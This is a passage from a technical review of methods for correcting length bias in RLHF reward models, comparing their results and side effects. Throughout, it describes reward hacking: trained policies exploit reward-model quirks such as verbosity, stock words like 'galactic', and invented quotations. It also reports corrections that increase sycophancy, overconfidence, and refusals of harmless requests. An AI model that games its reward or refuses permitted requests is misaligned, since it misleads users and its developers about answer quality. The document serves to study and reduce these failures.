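Changing an answer's length while keeping its content shows whether a reward model's preference depends on length. Suppose the model scores a long answer A above a short answer B. If A loses after GPT-4o-mini shortens it to B's length, or after B is lengthened to match A, the original preference depended on length. Kim and colleagues flagged a pair as biased when more than half of its rewrites reversed the preference, and 47.4% of pairs met this criterion.

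One correction trains the reward model on the flagged pairs with the preferences reversed, for example to prefer answer B to a shortened version of answer A. It also trains the model to prefer original answers to worse ones of the same length. Because the two answers in each new pair are about equally long, length can't explain which one wins. Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterfactual pairs, by contrast, always added length to the rejected answer, which can teach a reward model that longer answers are worse.

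The retrained reward models were still weak. On Chatbot Arena pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, which is about chance. The average score on RewardBench was also close to 50%. Even so, PPO against the retrained model raised the policy's win rate over Llama-2-7B-chat from 28.5% to 32.6%, and its length-controlled win rate from 19.0% to 37.2%, with answers 45% shorter. Given the reward model's low accuracy, this gain probably did not come from scoring content more accurately.

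The method treats length as irrelevant whenever content is equal, whatever the prompt. It also tests only pairs in which the longer answer had won, so it would not detect a reward model that unfairly favoured short answers.

### Reward model: separate outputs for quality and length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two outputs instead of one, q for quality and ℓ for length. Both are weighted sums of the same internal features. Training fits q + ℓ to the preference labels as usual, and also minimises

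|corr(q, tokens)| − corr(ℓ, tokens) + |w_q · w_ℓ|

The first term pushes the correlation between the quality score q and length towards zero, and the second makes ℓ rise with length. The third makes the weights w_q and w_ℓ perpendicular, so that q and ℓ draw on different features. Developers then discard ℓ and train the policy on q alone.

With Vicuna-7B and about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, *ODIN* cut the rank correlation between score and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight students compared policies whose answers were about equally long, and preferred those trained with *ODIN* to those trained on an ordinary reward with a length penalty. The margin grew with answer length.

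The constraint can also remove deserved credit. If the best answers to some kind of question are usually long, a quality score that must be uncorrelated with length can't fully reward them. When Kim and colleagues rebuilt the method on a 3-billion-parameter model, the trained policy's answers were half as long as those of a policy trained with the ordinary reward model, and its win rate was 11.3%, compared with 28.5% for the other policy.

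### Subtracting a fitted length curve

Developers can also correct the scores of an existing reward model without retraining it. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length. The algorithm in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* estimates this bias from a large batch of scored answers:

1. For each answer, take the answers closest to it in length, giving more weight to the closest.
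2. Fit a straight line of score against length to those neighbours, and read off its value at the answer's own length.
3. Give less weight to answers whose scores lie far from the fitted values, then fit again.

Subtracting the fitted value from each score gives the calibrated score. The local lines together form a curve, so the correction per character can vary with length. In an invented example, the curve rises from 1.5 at 300 characters to 2.4 at 900 and then stays flat. A 300-character answer that scored 2.0 drops to 0.5, and a 900-character answer that scored 2.6 drops to 0.2, so the shorter one now ranks higher. The correction is the same at 900 and 1,500 characters, while a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character would subtract another 0.6 at the longer length.

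Across 33 reward models, calibration raised the RewardBench score by an average of 3.11 points, compared with 2.18 for a fixed length penalty. The effect of calibration on individual models ranged from a loss of about one point to a gain of more than nine, and strongly biased models gained the most. DPO training on calibrated labels also improved length-controlled win rates in all four combinations of chat model and reward model that Huang and colleagues tested.

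The method assumes that, on average, true quality does not depend on length. If longer answers are better, the curve includes some of that quality, and subtracting it penalises them unfairly. The fit also combines answers to different prompts. In the earlier example of pooled correlation, the longer answer to each prompt scored one point lower, but the prompt with longer answers had higher scores overall. A straight line through those four points rises by 0.88 per 100 tokens. Subtracting it would widen the longer answer's deficit from 1 point to 1.88, even though the reward model already scored the shorter answer to each prompt higher.

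### A curve learned during training

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, retrain the reward model using a learned curve of score against length. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts with an ordinary reward model and trains a small network to predict its scores from length alone. The reward model then trains on the preference labels again, with a penalty for any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps so that the curve adjusts as the bias changes.

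The learned curve for length bias rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. A per-token penalty that matched the steep part would keep growing after the bias had levelled off, so it would penalize long answers too much.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The last two columns describe the answers of a chat model trained with DPO on each reward model's labels.

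| Reward model | Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | Average tokens | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Fixed length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 58.9% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 62.2% |

FiMi-RM's overall accuracy was slightly lower than the ordinary model's (69.8% against 70.1%), but its chat model won more often even without the length correction. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that zero correlation with length may be the wrong target, because people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. The small network's only input is the number of tokens, so it can't take into account whether a user has asked for detail.

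### Restoring length where the question needs it

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, keep the length output that ODIN discards and let the prompt decide how much it counts:

score = q(prompt, answer) + w(prompt) × ℓ(prompt, answer)

The weight w comes from a third output that depends only on the prompt, so it can be large for a request for a detailed explanation and small for a simple factual question.

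They compared this adaptive method with length balancing and ODIN on WebGPT, using Vicuna-7B. The table shows how often each reward model disagreed with the label, and the average answer length after PPO. The starting model's answers averaged 198 tokens.

| Reward model | Errors, longer answer preferred | Errors, shorter answer preferred | Tokens after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19% | 64% | 261 |
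| Length-balanced data | 44% | 37% | 125 |
| ODIN | 45% | 39% | 206 |
| Adaptive | 30% | 47% | 228 |

GPT-4o preferred the adaptive policy's answers in 37% of comparisons with the ordinary policy, and the ordinary policy's in 28%. The length-balancing policy did much worse, winning 25% and losing 45%, and wrote the shortest answers.

Bu and colleagues call a question "length-sensitive" if annotators preferred the longer of its two answers. This doesn't establish that the question needed a long reply, because the longer answer may have won by chance or because it was correct. The weight w is trained on the same labels. If annotators favour length more on controversial topics, as *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found, training may set w as if those topics needed long answers. The adaptive reward model was also slightly less accurate than the ordinary one with two other base models and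 on Stack.

### How often reward models pick the longer answer

The accuracies in these studies allow a rough estimate of how often each reward model scores the longer answer higher. In *ODIN*'s test data, for example, people preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs. The model agreed with them on 82.4% of those pairs, and wrongly picked the longer answer in 54.6% of the rest:

0.66 × 0.824 + 0.34 × 0.546 ≈ 73%

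The WebGPT row assumes that people preferred the longer answer in 56% of test pairs, as in the dataset overall.

| Test data | People | Ordinary reward model | ODIN | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 66% | 78% | 73% | not tested |
| Helpful and harmless | 58% | 65% | 63% | 57% (FiMi-RM) |
| WebGPT | 56% | 73% | 48% | 59% (adaptive) |

ODIN still picked the longer answer more often than people did on two of the datasets, and less often on WebGPT. The near-zero correlation between its reward and answer length on OpenAssistant is therefore misleading, probably because that figure pools answers to different prompts. The newer methods pick the longer answer about as often as people do, but they may still pick it on questions where people prefer the shorter one.

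### Policy training: scaling the reward

Other methods leave the reward model alone and change how training uses its score. Subtracted length penalties had worsened performance, a problem that *Reward Bias Substitution* also notes in the training of reasoning models, so Li and colleagues propose dividing the reward instead, in a method called GR3 (group relative reward rescaling):

adjusted reward = R / (1 + α × L / L̄)

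R is the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, L is the answer's length in tokens, L̄ is the average length of the answers sampled for the same prompt, and α sets the strength of the correction. With subtraction, cutting 100 tokens raises the reward of a useless answer as much as that of a good one. With division, the increase is proportional to R, so a useless answer gains almost nothing by being short.

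In an invented example, a 300-token answer earns a reward of 0.9 and a 12-token request for clarification earns 0.05. If training subtracts λ per 100 tokens, the request scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.3. Under GR3, the request scores higher only if α exceeds about 32, while Li and colleagues used 0.33 for mathematics and 0.00133 for chat. If the request's reward were below 0.036, it couldn't score higher at any α, because the full answer would then earn more reward per token.

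The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The Arena-Hard-Auto scores have no length correction, while the AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates.

| | Arena-Hard-Auto | Tokens | AlpacaEval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Standard GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

GR3 kept all of GRPO's improvement without the extra length. Results were similar for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, although its Arena-Hard-Auto answers grew from 1,139 to 1,377 tokens.

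### How so small a penalty can work

With α at 0.00133, an answer of average length loses only about 0.13% of its reward. This is enough, possibly because Li and colleagues calculate R by subtracting a reference answer's score from the answer's score and passing the difference through the logistic function from the DPO loss.

Early in training, two answers might have differences of 0 and 1, which give rewards of 0.5 and 0.73. The length penalty is negligible compared with that gap. Later, when the policy easily beats the reference, differences of 6 and 7 give rewards of 0.9975 and 0.9991. If the better answer is twice the average length, its extra penalty of about 0.0013 nearly cancels its lead of 0.0016. GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which magnifies such small gaps in reward. This fits the observation that answers grew longer at first and then became shorter.

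The same mechanism could make answers too short. If leaving out a step barely lowers the reward model's score, training favors the shorter answer. Li and colleagues prove that when nearly all answers in a group have the top reward, longer-than-average answers tend to lose probability, however small α is. They leave out groups in which every answer has the top reward. In mathematics, raising α to 1 shortened answers considerably, but accuracy improved less.

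The group average depends on the prompt only through the length of the answers the policy already writes. If every sampled answer to the egg question has about 400 tokens, the formula treats 400 tokens as normal.

Arora and Zanette's method also compares answers within a group, but it did much worse. It measures how many standard deviations an answer's length is from the group's average. On easy questions the lengths barely differ, so a few extra tokens count as a large excess. At its stronger setting, the method cut answers on a set of 500 mathematics problems to 1,265 tokens, but accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 88.7% for GR3. One model trained this way, when asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by a quarter turn, wrote a single line of working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

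### Penalties written during training

All these corrections require developers to choose the attribute in advance. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, instead have a language model identify bad habits as they appear. Their system, Dynalize, works alongside an ordinary reward model:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and their reward scores.
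2. It describes a flaw that high-scoring answers share. The system adds at most one new penalty at a time, and only if the flaw appears in answers to at least two prompts.
3. A smaller model checks every training answer against the current list and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each match.
4. The system drops a penalty once the policy stops triggering it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write counselling replies and, separately, short stories. When they used the reward model alone, the reward kept rising, but scores on outside benchmarks rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

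| | Counselling (MindEval, 1 to 6) | Stories (EQ-Bench, 0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 58.9 |
| Reward model alone, late in training | 3.39 | 56.0 |
| Dynalize, late in training | 3.84 | 60.8 |

Dynalize did better than the best checkpoint without it. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, but two other judges gave similar results for counselling.

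Most of the 20 counselling penalties targeted added length, such as long restatements of the client's words or several questions at once. In one conversation, a client said that irritation "kinda took over". The policy trained on the reward model alone replied with a recap of the client's week, a list of three exercises and several questions. With Dynalize, the policy briefly asked what the client had done, said or felt in that moment. The short reply was still useful because it asked for information the client had not yet given.

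The penalties could also make replies too short. One penalizes long lists of specific instructions, which some users need, while a generic question may trigger no penalty. The instructions for finding flaws gave "length inflation" as a typical example but did not mention excessive brevity.

A follow-up experiment suggests that this risk is real. Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs, in which a high-scoring reply with no penalties was preferred to one with at least one penalty. Accuracy on held-out preferences barely changed, and a policy trained on the new reward alone still improved early and then got worse. When they used Dynalize with the new reward model, most penalties were still for excess length, but two were for short replies with little content. One of these covered closings such as "Night." and "Talk soon." that ignored what the client had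 shared. Retraining had probably made the reward model favour some short, uninformative replies, though the penalty list doesn't show how common they were. Dynalize could still catch them because it kept examining new answers.

### What guides each correction

The methods differ in what they use as a guide to the right length.

| Method | Guide to length | Depends on the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs (Kim and colleagues) | None | No |
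| ODIN | None | No |
| Calibration (Huang and colleagues) | Typical score at each length | No |
| FiMi-RM (Zhao and colleagues) | Learned curve of score against length | No |
| Adaptive reward (Bu and colleagues) | Weight predicted from the prompt | Yes, but learned from biased labels |
| GR3 (Li and colleagues) | Average length of the policy's own answers | Yes, but only through what the policy writes |
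| Dynalize (Baldo and colleagues) | A judging model's reading of the conversation | Yes, but with penalties mostly against excess |

None of these corrections directly measures how much the user needs. Developers could create short, sufficient answers for the training prompts, like those in the measurement panel, and use their length instead of the group average in GR3's formula. They would also have to keep the penalty constant for answers shorter than this length, because GR3 always favours the shorter of two answers with equal reward.

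## What happens when only one attribute is corrected

A correction that removes exactly the unfair credit for length can still make answers worse, because an answer's attributes tend to change together. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues study corrections that target one attribute and end up changing another.

### How a correction reaches other attributes

Suppose the reference model gives two replies to the egg question equally often. One is just "six minutes", and the other adds ten tokens of doubt about the size of the egg. The reward model gives 0.05 points per token, so the extra tokens add 0.5, but it subtracts 0.4 for sounding unsure. The hedged reply therefore scores 0.1 higher, and with β at 0.1 the optimal policy gives it 73% of the time.

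When a developer removes the credit for length, the hedged reply scores 0.4 lower than the unhedged one, and the optimal policy hedges only 2% of the time. The reward model had always penalized hedging, but the credit for length had offset the penalty.

Both halves of this example have some support. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised hedged answers, and hedging adds words. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight chat models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the post, answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than answers that didn't. A penalty on length could therefore favour telling people that they were right.

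The link between length and sycophancy depends on how sycophancy is measured. When the researchers measured it by the models' separate verdicts on who was at fault, they found no reliable relation to length. An earlier abstract of *Reward Bias Substitution* reported that the link reversed when human and AI judges disagreed, but the later version drops that claim.

### Twelve training runs

To test whether a length penalty has such side effects in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained the chat model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO. The reward was the score from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model minus λ points for every 100 tokens, the same formula as in the earlier example where a clarification request outscored a full answer. They set λ to 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value. Each run lasted 600 steps on general chat prompts.

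The models then answered 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA and stated how likely each answer was to be right. They also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 500 questions on which a simulated user challenged their first answer.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens on chat prompts | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
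| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Confidence ranks a right answer above a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The fifth row gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence doesn't help tell them apart. At λ = 8, the model answered fewer trivia questions correctly, stated higher confidence, and was worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its multiple-choice accuracy stayed about the same, and its tendency to give in when challenged didn't change significantly. At λ = 4, only the fall in length was statistically significant.

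Preference training might itself make a model overconfident, so comparing the λ = 8 models only with the model before training would not isolate the effect of the penalty. The runs with λ = 0 used the same training, reward model and prompts but no penalty. The model's confidence and trivia accuracy did not change in those runs, so the penalty caused the damage at λ = 8.

It is less clear how it did so. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points at λ = 0 and by 43 at λ = 8. Falling accuracy accounts for 15 points of that increase, and rising confidence for only 4. Dropping hedges would make a model sound more confident, but it doesn't explain why the model would answer fewer trivia questions correctly. The researchers did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores to the trained model's more confident answers, which would have been more direct evidence.

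The size of the drop is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions per run, sampling error alone would account for only about three points either way, so the four runs must have differed considerably.

Correcting one attribute can be worthwhile even if it leaves or causes a problem elsewhere. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, the policy trained by PPO with a length penalty was overly cautious but still seems to have been better overall than the policy from ordinary PPO. GPT-4 compared both with a third policy, trained by the paper's own method, on prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. For Llama 3 8B, the third policy beat the ordinary PPO policy 78% of the time but the length-penalised one only 52% of the time.

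### Possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing a policy trained on the original score with one trained on the corrected score. They check whether true quality changed and whether any irrelevant attribute besides the targeted one changed. An attribute is irrelevant if it makes no difference to true quality once the prompt and the other attributes are fixed.

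| True quality | Other irrelevant attributes unchanged | Another irrelevant attribute changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The study classifies the λ = 8 runs as harmful substitution, treating trivia accuracy as true quality and stated confidence as the irrelevant attribute. Both choices are open to question. Without the four-point rise in stated confidence, the same runs would count as overcorrection. The policies were also trained on chat prompts, and the study reports the length of their chat answers but not the quality. Shorter chat answers may have been better for users even though trivia accuracy fell.

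Overcorrection can have two causes, which call for different remedies. The penalty may be too strong, in which case a weaker one improves quality. Or the attribute may carry real information, in which case even a weak penalty can do harm. The researchers suggest repeating the training with the penalty at several partial strengths to find out which cause applies.

### Why a fixed test set can't tell them apart

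Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, as RewardBench does. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can always distinguish between success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection, even if it uses the true quality of every answer.

The proof builds four cases with identical test results and different outcomes. Describe each answer by three numbers, which we can call length, confidence and correctness. True quality is correctness alone, while the reward model adds up all three:

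original score = length + confidence + correctness

corrected score = confidence + correctness

All four cases use the same test set, the same two scores and the same definition of true quality, so their test results are identical. They differ only in the reference model, specifically in how length correlates with the other two attributes among the answers it tends to write.

The outcome then follows from the formula for the optimal policy. If the reference model's answers follow a joint bell curve in which each attribute has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, rewarding length raises the average of every attribute by its correlation with length, divided by β. Removing that reward takes the increase away again:

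change in an attribute's average = −(its correlation with length) / β

The table shows the four cases with β at 1.

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
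| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Removing the reward for length helps if the reference model's longer answers tend to be less correct, and hurts if they tend to be more correct. A test that doesn't include the reference model can't show which is the case.

The example also shows that "substitution" is a slightly misleading name. In the harmful case, confidence falls because the reward for length had been raising it. The corrected score gives confidence the same weight as before, so no pressure has moved from length to confidence. Confidence would rise, as it did in the training runs, only if longer answers were less confident, as in the egg example.

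The theorem shows only that fixed tests can fail, not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and colleagues in which a reward model's RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of answers picked by best-of-N, and 0.61 with the quality of policies trained by PPO. They also cite a study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the worst of four policies, though the policies' average scores differed by only 1.2 points and came from single runs. So fixed tests are useful for discarding poor reward models, but they are weak evidence that a particular correction worked.

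A developer who knows β can also partly get around the theorem if the test answers come from the reference model. Weighting each answer by exp(score / β) gives an estimate of what the optimal policy would do, but this estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference model rarely gives.

A separate weakness of tests that only count correct rankings is that they miss changes in the spread of scores. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. In the earlier example with two equally good answers, doubling the scores would raise the share of longer answers from 91% to 99% if β started at 0.1. A correction can change the spread unintentionally, so the researchers recommend reporting it before and after the correction. GRPO is less exposed to this problem because it rescales rewards within each group.

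### Testing on the trained model's own answers

A second theorem gives a test that does work:

1. Start from one reference model and train two policies, one on the original score and one on the corrected score. Best-of-N with each score is a cheaper substitute.
2. Sample new answers from both.
3. Measure the change in true quality and in every irrelevant attribute other than the targeted one.
4. Look up the outcome in the table of outcomes above.

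The proof is short because these measurements define the outcomes. The test also works for DPO, including versions with a length penalty in the loss, because it requires only the two policies, not a separate reward model. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a second reference model from a different family.

Nobody can measure true quality exactly, and a judge that shares the reward model's biases would approve of the answers those biases produce. Measurements are also noisy, so the researchers count an attribute as changed only if the difference exceeds its margin of error. They deliberately don't adjust for checking many attributes at once. With ten independent attributes and a 5% false alarm rate for each, a correction with no side effects would have a 40% chance of appearing to have at least one.

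The list of attributes can never be complete either. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy of the same Skywork reward model that the twelve runs used. Of 17 candidate attributes, the reward model favoured 10 that an AI judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. Few developers would think to track either of these, so a clean result means only that none of the listed attributes changed.

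### Two published corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues applied this thinking to two corrections for length: the fitted length curve from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* and Fein and colleagues' removal of a length direction. They had a model with 1 billion parameters write 64 answers to each prompt, then took the answer that each of five reward models scored highest, with and without the corrections.

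Calibration appeared to work very well on AlpacaEval chat prompts. The mean absolute pooled correlation between length and score across the five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Best-of-N depends instead on the within-prompt correlations, which the table shows.

| Reward model | Chat, original | Chat, calibrated | Chat, direction removed | Maths, original | Maths, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
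| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | +0.297 | +0.015 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | +0.022 | +0.112 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | −0.024 | +0.074 |

On chat prompts, calibration switched all three Skywork models from mildly preferring longer answers to preferring shorter ones, and strengthened the AllenAI model's preference for shorter answers. On school mathematics, it made all four newer models favour longer answers more than before. This is probably because hard problems get both longer solutions and lower scores, so subtracting a curve fitted across problems raises the scores of longer solutions relative to shorter ones.

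The effect on the chosen answers was much smaller. After a correction for length, the calibrated models' choices on chat prompts beat the original models' choices between 48.2% and 51.2% of the time. Two reward models did significantly worse and two did significantly better. In mathematics, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for every reward model except AllenAI's, whose accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

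These results qualify the original findings without overturning them. In the calibration paper, chat models trained with DPO on calibrated labels had length-controlled win rates roughly 7 to 9.5 percentage points higher than those trained on uncalibrated labels, according to Lamparth and colleagues. The new test involved no policy training and used one untuned setting of the calibration method. It also suited the rival correction, whose direction is derived from long and short answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and Fein co-authored both that correction and the re-test, so a comparison by an independent group would be more convincing.

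### Thirty methods without the full evidence

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, including most of those in the previous section. None reported enough to show that its correction worked without side effects.

| Evidence on the trained or selected answers | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but other attributes went largely unmeasured | 12 |
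| The correction's effect on quality was not measured or not isolated | 13 |

The five include length balancing, length-regularised DPO and both of the re-tested corrections. The evidence against length-regularised DPO is disputed. With β at 0.05, the length penalty lowered the win rate on Reddit summaries from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues called this change statistically insignificant, but *Reward Bias Substitution* calls it significant. With 256 answers from each model, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors, which supports calling it significant, although this setting was the worst of several.

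ODIN, FiMi-RM and the method based on matched pairs are among the twelve. Because the evidence is missing, the developers of these methods can't rule out a change in something they didn't measure. This doesn't mean the methods failed, and several clearly improved the answers by the measures their developers used.

One of the twelve did track a behaviour close to the empty replies. Srivastava and colleagues counted refusals of harmless requests and found that their corrected reward model picked them 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than the uncorrected one at every value of N they tried.

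### When less bias means more credit for short refusals

A much larger shift of this kind appeared in a reward model that researchers had corrected for length and formatting. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) sampled many slightly altered versions of a 9-billion-parameter reward model and recorded how its error on each training pair varied with its error on a benchmark. They used this to estimate which pairs to weight up or down to get a desired change on the benchmark, then retrained the model with the new weights.

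In the benchmark, RM-Bench, the longer or more heavily formatted answer is the worse one in "hard" pairs and the better one in "easy" pairs. The researchers aimed for higher accuracy on hard pairs and lower accuracy on easy ones, since a model that relies on style does too well on the easy pairs.

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
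| Reweighted | 73.6% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
| Reweighted with separate targets for each subject | 82.0% | 52.6% | 68.6% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed in the first reweighted model, but it fell by 44.1 percentage points on easy pairs whose prompts sound risky yet deserve an answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs that preferred a full answer to a short refusal. The method had reduced the weight of these pairs because the longer response wins, which looks like length bias. This left the reward model with much less training signal favoring answers over refusals.

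Setting a separate target for each subject reduced the loss on easy pairs overall, but it lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 77.4% to 73.1%. The simpler version lowered it to 76.0%.

Wang and colleagues' result is the closest evidence so far that correcting for length can raise the scores of short, uninformative replies. They did not train a chat model on the corrected scores, so we don't know how often such a model would refuse. The short replies were refusals, not requests for clarification, but a preference pair in which a full answer is ranked above a needless clarifying question would look like length bias in the same way.

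### Clarification requests in the twelve runs

Lamparth and colleagues did not count clarification requests or refusals in their training runs, and the measures they reported don't show how common these were. If the λ = 8 models had replaced 18% of their chat answers with 12-token questions and left the rest at 204 tokens, the average length would have fallen to the observed 170 tokens. Shortening every answer could have produced the same average.

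The trivia results don't settle it either. The researchers think abstention is unlikely to explain the fall in accuracy, partly because an AI judge compared each reply with a known correct answer. But a reply that declines to answer or asks what the question means wouldn't match that answer, so it would count as wrong. The rise in stated confidence is better evidence against abstention, since a model that often declined to answer would be unlikely to report higher confidence.

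Both penalties exceed the threshold of 3.125 from the earlier invented example, but that figure doesn't apply to a reward model with a different scale. The twelve trained models already cover several penalty strengths, so counting their question-only replies would settle the matter.
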